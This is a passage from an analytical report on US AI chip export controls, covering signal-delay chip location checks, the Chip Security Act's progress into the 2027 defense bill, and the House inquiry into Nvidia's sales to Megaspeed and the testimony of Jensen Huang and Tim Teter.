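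The best-known method uses signal delay. A trusted computer at a known location, say in Singapore, sends a random number over the internet to the chip. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the computer measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel through optical fiber at no more than about 200 kilometers per millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so the chip can be at most about 100 kilometers away for each millisecond of delay.

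If the reply arrives in 8 milliseconds, the chip is within 800 kilometers of Singapore and can't be in China. Guangzhou is about 2,600 kilometers away, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds even over a perfectly straight cable. An operator in Guangzhou can only add delay, which makes the chip look farther away. A relay in Malaysia wouldn't help, because without the secret key it would have to forward the number to Guangzhou and wait for the answer.

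A slow reply is harder to interpret. Cables take detours and networks get congested, so a delay of 50 milliseconds could mean that the chip is in Guangzhou or in a badly connected building in Malaysia. More trusted computers in more places would narrow down the location, but the method is much better at telling countries apart than at finding an address. It would work poorly in northern Thailand, parts of which are less than 200 kilometers from China.

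Signal delay would work well against the fraud alleged in the Supermicro case, because a dummy server contains no working chip and can't sign anything, regardless of its label. The test can also run every day, while an officer might visit once a year.

A smuggler could simply disconnect the chip. BIS then couldn't tell where it went, and the owner may have an innocent explanation, such as a power failure or a delay in installation. But if a thousand chips in one building stop responding in the same week, BIS at least knows where to send one of its few officers. Measuring signal delay can't detect remote use, since rented chips stay where they are. It would also fail if someone extracted the secret key from the chip, and it couldn't locate chips that have already reached China without the feature.

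The bill would also require license holders to tell the government about credible evidence that someone had diverted a chip or tampered with it, according to PolicySoup's *Chip Security Act*. The August 2025 amendment applied this duty to anyone with a license "or other authorization" to export. It isn't clear how many sales to Southeast Asia the duty would have covered before the license requirement of November 2026.

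The Committee approved a substitute text 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* describes it as requiring the Commerce Department to establish "chip security mechanisms", a broad term that could include more than signal delay. By November the draft allowed facility inspections, company attestations or location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

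The choice among those options may matter more than anything else in the bill. If an attestation satisfies the law, a smuggler who has already lied about the end user can meet the requirement with another false statement.

### The case against mandatory tracking

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster has since said that Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America reported that Nvidia never put this in writing and didn't respond to questions about it, so Foster is the only source for the quotation. He also co-leads the bill and has an interest in making it look practical.

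Nvidia's own products now support Foster's argument, though. *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* (Dille, 2026) covered the company's November 30 announcement. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia will require customers outside the United States that rent out AI computing to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. It will be hard for Nvidia to keep calling tracking infeasible while making it a condition of sale. The company could still argue that a voluntary program is better than a legal mandate because it can change its software faster than Congress can change a law.

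Nvidia has also argued publicly against building backdoors and kill switches into chips, saying hackers could exploit them. This is a good argument against a remote off switch but a weaker one against locating chips by signal delay, which needs only a signed reply and gives nobody control of the chip. Even so, a foreign government might not believe that the feature does nothing more, and might prefer chips from a country that doesn't ask for it.

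The burden would fall mainly on lawful buyers. They would have to explain every outage and keep machines reachable from outside, which some secure data centers deliberately avoid, while smugglers could just disconnect theirs. In return, the bill's supporters offer the possibility, raised in its text, that better detection could allow more flexible export controls and larger, faster shipments to partner countries. That would help a Malaysian cloud company waiting for a license, but the bill would impose the requirement without guaranteeing the benefit.

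### Controls as something to trade

The Democrats' main complaint is that the administration may be unwilling to keep the controls at all. At the June 2025 hearing, Meeks asked Kessler whether he had approved any export controls to give the administration leverage in trade negotiations. Kessler denied it and said BIS imposed controls to promote "national security and foreign policy interests".

A month later the administration reversed its ban on exporting the H20 to China. Commerce Secretary Lutnick told a reporter that the chips had gone into "the trade deals with the magnets", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 controls "a negotiating chip". Meeks and Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the Select Committee on China, wrote to Lutnick that these remarks contradicted Kessler's sworn testimony (Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2025).

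The contradiction isn't quite as clear as they made it seem. Kessler was explaining why BIS imposes controls, and the administration could have restricted the H20 for security reasons in April and then traded the restriction away in July. That hardly helps the administration, though, because if the chip was dangerous enough to ban, China's agreement to sell magnets presumably didn't make it safe.

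At the November 2025 hearing, Kamlager-Dove warned that other countries might now see any new restriction as a restart of the trade war instead of a security measure. That could make it harder to get help from Malaysia or Singapore, whose customs officers are better placed than American officials to stop a shipment.

By July 2026 BIS had gone eight months without adding to its blacklist, the Entity List, and as part of a deal with Beijing it had suspended a rule extending the list to companies' affiliates. Legis1 reported that critics in both parties took the freeze as evidence that trade diplomacy came first. The freeze matters for smuggling because the list is one of BIS's main tools against a foreign front company once an officer has found it.

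Kessler answered by citing the enforcement record, in which penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. The increase counts against the claim that the administration has lost interest in enforcement. But it doesn't address Meeks's objection, because a government can fine companies heavily for breaking a rule and still give up the rule in a negotiation.

One remedy is to put the controls into law so that a president can't trade them away without Congress's approval. FDD Action made this argument for the April bills, and it also applies to the measures that lawmakers have since tried to attach to the defense bill.

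### The defense bill

The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* still listed passage in the House and the Senate as pending that spring, after the Committee's unanimous vote. By July 2026, supporters were trying to add the bill and two others to the annual National Defense Authorization Act. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's objections.

The two companion bills go well beyond smuggling. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act concerns chipmaking equipment and would give allies 150 days to align their controls with American ones.

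By mid-October the House had passed its defense bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The chip measures gained support in November, after reports about a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former Megaspeed executive. A proposed amendment to the Senate bill included chip security requirements (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify*). House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "a developing consensus" on limiting exports (Reuters, 2026, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*).

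Tim Scott, whose Senate Banking Committee handles export controls, agreed on December 3 to attach all three bills to the defense bill. Politico called this a "significant endorsement", according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reported that Scott was the last lawmaker who needed to approve the measures, and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them. By Faisal's account, the Chip Security Act would require "location tracking or inventory monitoring", so the final text may still let exporters comply without using signal delay to locate chips.

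None of this was law as of December 4. Congressional leaders expected to release the text within days, and both chambers still had to vote on it. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution thought President Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defense bill because he wanted the military spending. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65%, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). But in 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to remove another chip export measure, the GAIN AI Act, from that year's defense bill.

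## The Megaspeed inquiry

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia and rented out computing time on them, including to Chinese customers. US investigators have looked into whether it also sent chips to China, which would be smuggling. Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing, and no charges against it are public.

The Committee spent most of 2025 and 2026 questioning the agency that enforces the export controls, then turned to Nvidia, which designs the chips, in November 2026. It worked with the Select Committee on China, and within a month Nvidia's chief executive and top lawyer were answering questions about Megaspeed under oath.

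### The allegations

Commerce Department investigators began examining Megaspeed in 2024, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). The inquiry became public in October 2025, when news reports described investigations by the United States and Singapore. Reporters also found that Megaspeed had imported more Nvidia hardware than its known data centers seemed able to hold.

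The missing chips might have gone to China, to a data center the reporters didn't know about, or into storage until a building was ready. Some of Megaspeed's equipment in Malaysia seems to have been in crates that month.

*The Wall Street Journal* has reported on records of nearly $12 billion of chips that Megaspeed arranged for Chinese companies between March 2024 and June 2025. If the chips stayed in Malaysia and Indonesia and Chinese companies rented them, the deals were probably lawful at the time. Sending the chips on to China would have been smuggling. The chips may also have stayed in Malaysia and Indonesia while the real buyer was a Chinese company's local subsidiary, which would have needed a license. Customer names and prices aren't enough to establish which of these happened, but delivery records might be.

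Nvidia said in 2025 that it had investigated Megaspeed and found no diversion. Malaysia's trade ministry had already begun requiring a permit, in July 2025, to export American AI chips or ship them through the country. The rule gives Malaysian customs its own reason to stop a shipment to China, but it does not address chip rentals.

### Getting Nvidia to testify

Three House chairmen wrote to Nvidia in November 2026: Mast for the Committee, Moolenaar for the Select Committee on China, and Rick Crawford for the Intelligence Committee. The majority later said that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had 27 days to prepare for his December 1 interview, which would date the request to November 4. Huang resigned soon afterwards but was back in the job before he testified. Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings* reported that by November 12 senior Democrats on two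 tax committees were investigating the administration's dealings with the company.

Huang and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, agreed to appear voluntarily, so the Committee did not have to vote on subpoenas. The chairmen said in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Jensen Huang and Nvidia Agree to Appear Before Congress* (2026) that Americans needed answers on Nvidia's role "in allowing dangerous PRC actors to access our most advanced chips". The word "access" covers both lawful rental and smuggling.

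On November 19, the same day BIS restricted rentals, Mast released license data showing that the government had approved 879,868 chips for lawful export to China. That is about three times Epoch's central estimate of the number of chips smuggled in 2025, but some of the approved chips may never ship.

### What Nvidia knew about its customer

Huang answered questions for nearly 12 hours on December 1. That evening, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority published its own account, *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). The majority wrote that Huang didn't know or recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, how much revenue they brought in, whether Megaspeed had subsidiaries, or what checks Nvidia had made on the company.

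Mast and Moolenaar released the 253-page transcript three days later. It broadly supports the majority's account, but Huang seems somewhat better informed than in the summary. *Jensen Huang transcript shows ‘a willful blindness’, House chairs say* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he put sales to Megaspeed at "a few billion dollars". That doesn't necessarily conflict with the *Journal*'s $12 billion, since servers cost more than the chips inside them and Megaspeed may not have completed every deal. NPR's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026) reports that Huang also said Nvidia's site visits to Megaspeed had found no evidence to support the smuggling claims. The majority left that statement out of its five takeaways.

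The chairmen's list of highlights begins with the 138 uses of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know". The number of "I don't know" answers is a poor measure of evasion because lawmakers asked about so many subjects, including the husband of a former business contact. It is more telling that Huang couldn't describe the checks on a customer worth billions.

Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, testified that US authorities sought records related to Megaspeed in late 2024 and that BIS asked Nvidia for a broad set of its sales records in May 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026). Nvidia also knew that the Commerce Department had carried out end-use checks on Megaspeed in late 2024, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away' about Megaspeed* (2026). Nvidia therefore had good reason to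 examine Megaspeed closely well before the press did, although none of this proves that chips were diverted.

It isn't clear how thoroughly Nvidia checked for diversion. Teter told the committees that Nvidia's staff had not physically verified every chip at Megaspeed and couldn't rule out small-scale diversion, or diversion after a visit. Huang's statement about the site visits can therefore be true and still be weak evidence against diversion. The dummy servers alleged in the Supermicro case suggest that even a completed inspection can miss diverted chips.

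According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), Teter also said that in 2025 he might not have taken a failure to locate up to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling. For a buyer of Megaspeed's size, 50 missing chips could easily be a bookkeeping error. However, one of the shipments that law enforcement stopped in the Florida case also contained 50 H200s.

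### When Nvidia stopped selling

Teter testified that he put Megaspeed on Nvidia's no-sell list in October 2025, after it refused Nvidia's staff full access to its Malaysian facilities. Megaspeed had told them they couldn't open crates because the Malaysian government was inspecting the site. "I wanted our people to be able to get in there and see everything", Teter said, according to Inquisitr.

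Nvidia's decision to stop selling to Megaspeed seems reasonable, and the company made it without a government order. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel* (2026), Moolenaar asked Teter why Nvidia had stopped when Megaspeed wasn't on a government entity list. But the decision also undercuts Nvidia's assurances about diversion, because its own lawyer thought the company had not seen enough. If Malaysian officials did inspect the crates, their findings would be much better evidence than Nvidia's visits.

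The date Nvidia blocked Megaspeed is in dispute. The Justice and Commerce departments have said it was June 2025. Teter said Nvidia had not told them that, and suggested that officials might have "read it in the reporting". He was "only sure that we did it in October", which leaves a small chance that Nvidia took some earlier step he had forgotten or didn't know about. If October is right, Nvidia kept Megaspeed off its no-sell list for about five months after BIS asked for the sales records.

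Zimmermann (2026), in *Nvidia didn’t tell US government it put Megaspeed on its no-sell list*, concluded more broadly from the testimony that Nvidia didn't tell the government about the listing. That would be a more serious lapse than a muddled date, because a customer under investigation had just kept its supplier from opening crates, and BIS would surely have wanted to know. Even the reporting duty in the Chip Security Act might not cover this, because a company could argue that a refused inspection isn't credible evidence of diversion.

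Huang and Teter also contradict each other. Huang testified that he learned of the block "quite a bit later" and that nobody had asked him about it. Teter said he told Huang "right away": "I told him that we should do it, and he accepted it." Both men were under oath, and at least one of them gave a wrong account, perhaps through bad memory. Teter's account is more specific, but he had a motive to shift blame, since Huang had spent much of the previous day naming him as the person responsible for compliance.

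The majority's December 2 summary gives the October date but omits this contradiction, which may be the most important thing in the interview. The contradiction became public only when Mast and Moolenaar released Teter's transcript on December 7. Nvidia's records should show when it changed the no-sell list, and an email or calendar entry might show when Huang heard. His messages may be less help, because he testified that he routinely deletes them (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview*, 2026).

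The block's effect is unclear. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Teter indicated that Nvidia may not have told the server manufacturers supplying Southeast Asia about it. If so, a manufacturer could have kept filling Megaspeed's orders without knowing anything was wrong. Nvidia also blocked Speedmatrix, a Megaspeed subsidiary, and since November has blocked other companies associated with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive.

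Neither Huang nor Teter seems to want responsibility for Nvidia's compliance system. Huang testified that Teter had "ultimate control" of it. Teter called it a "team and companywide effort" but acknowledged that the compliance department reported to the legal team he oversaw. On December 4, Nvidia disclosed that its investigation into Huang's conduct had uncovered "material weaknesses" in its internal controls over financial reporting. Those weaknesses are little indication of whether the company checks its customers properly.

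### Nvidia's questions to BIS

In 2025 Jensen Huang and two senior Nvidia executives, Jay Puri and Raymond Teh, met Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer to discuss a Singapore government investigation into her. Teter was not there but learned of the meeting by email, and understood that the executives wanted him to "find out what's going on". By the majority's account of his testimony, he spoke to Alice Huang and a Megaspeed attorney, then raised what he called a "strange issue" with Kessler at BIS, who sent him to the enforcement officials. When Teter asked them about the Megaspeed investigation, they replied that it would be "highly unusual" to discuss an ongoing case.

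Teter confirmed only that he asked about the investigation and got a polite refusal, so the majority's heading for this passage, "Teter Confirms NVIDIA Involvement in BIS Investigations into Megaspeed", overstates what he said. Even so, after talking to Megaspeed's lawyer, Teter went to Kessler, the head of the agency investigating Nvidia's customer, and Kessler referred him to the investigators instead of turning him away.

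*Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes a more serious version reported by *The New York Times*. Citing unnamed officials, the newspaper wrote that Teter contacted investigators in August 2025 and told them he had Kessler's permission. According to Public Trust Tracker, the Justice Department later requested and received the case. The Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book".

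Teter's testimony supports the account of the contact and Kessler's part in it, but doesn't show that the contact stopped anything. An agency may transfer a case to prosecutors because the case is getting stronger, or because a transfer is a convenient way to drop it. President Trump said on November 9 that the FBI was "looking into" a related matter involving Huang, but neither the FBI nor the Justice Department has confirmed an investigation.

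Either Mast or Meeks could ask BIS for its investigative evidence under § 4820. The dates on the file would show whether the investigation slowed after August 2025, so the Committee doesn't have to rely on Nvidia's lawyer for that.

Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him, gave him a conflict of interest. He testified that the relationship was both business and intimate, and that nobody at Nvidia knew of the personal side. Teter therefore went to BIS without knowing that his chief executive had a personal interest in the answer. Asked whether Huang had wanted this done as a favor to her, Teter said one "must consider the possibility". This is a suspicion, and Teter admitted to having "personal feelings" about Huang's reinstatement. Huang testified that she never lobbied him to oppose tighter export controls or to seek approval for chip sales to China.

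According to Inquisitr, CNBC reported that US intelligence had concluded Alice Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset, while CBS News called her only a suspect. China denies the allegation. Officials have reportedly told Congress that they had no evidence Beijing directed the relationship. The majority wrote on December 1 that she had "unmonitored access" to Huang's devices at least once. In the transcript, Huang first said he didn't believe she had, then recalled falling asleep in a room with her and the devices in Shanghai in 2024. The chairmen's December 4 release softened the claim to "could have had access".

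Teter's dealings with BIS went beyond Megaspeed. He testified that in early 2026 Kessler sent him draft security conditions for H200 sales to China. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Teter shared them with Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps other Chinese companies, collected their edits, and, at Kessler's request, presented their position on a call with US agencies. Agencies often ask companies to comment on draft rules that would affect them, but these conditions were meant to protect the United States from misuse of the chips in China, and BIS let the seller represent the buyers.

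### What the Democrats asked

In NPR's account, the Democrats asked mostly about Nvidia and the White House. Meeks pressed Huang on Nvidia's $25 million donation to President Trump's ballroom project and the decision a month later to allow H200 sales to China. Huang said the two were unrelated. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat on the Select Committee on China, asked about Trump's part in returning Huang to his job. Huang testified that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have the administration reassure Nvidia's board that Huang posed no national security risk and had not broken the law.

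Senate Democrats have gone further. On December 7, Richard Blumenthal wrote to Huang that the sequence of payments and approvals "bears every hallmark of a pay-to-play scheme". The timing is suspicious, but it is most of the public evidence so far. The allegation concerns sales that the government approved, so, like Amo's objection to the H200 decision a year earlier, it does not depend on whether anyone smuggled chips through Malaysia.

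### "No evidence of any AI chip diversion"

Huang said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". US authorities had sought Megaspeed records before 2025, but Huang may not have known about the request, and a request for records is not evidence of diversion. In December 2025, Nvidia called the report about DeepSeek's alleged use of smuggled Blackwells "far-fetched".

Huang was more careful under oath than in his earlier remarks. He said he had seen reports of chip smuggling, did not deny it, and called it a "complex problem", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. When lawmakers repeatedly asked whether he stood by his earlier remarks, he pointed instead to Nvidia's export compliance procedures. CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026) found that these answers had none of his earlier certainty.

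The majority titled its account of this exchange "Jensen Finally Admits AI Chip Diversion Exists", but the text of the account supports only that he stopped denying it. The transcript supports the title better. Huang said that after chips leave Nvidia, other companies build them into computers that end up in data centers and cloud services, and that there are "too many points of leakages" along the way. That is close to an admission, but it came late, after two men had pleaded guilty in American courts to smuggling-related charges over Nvidia chips.

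He did not extend it to Megaspeed. To the best of his knowledge, he testified, the company had not diverted Nvidia's chips.
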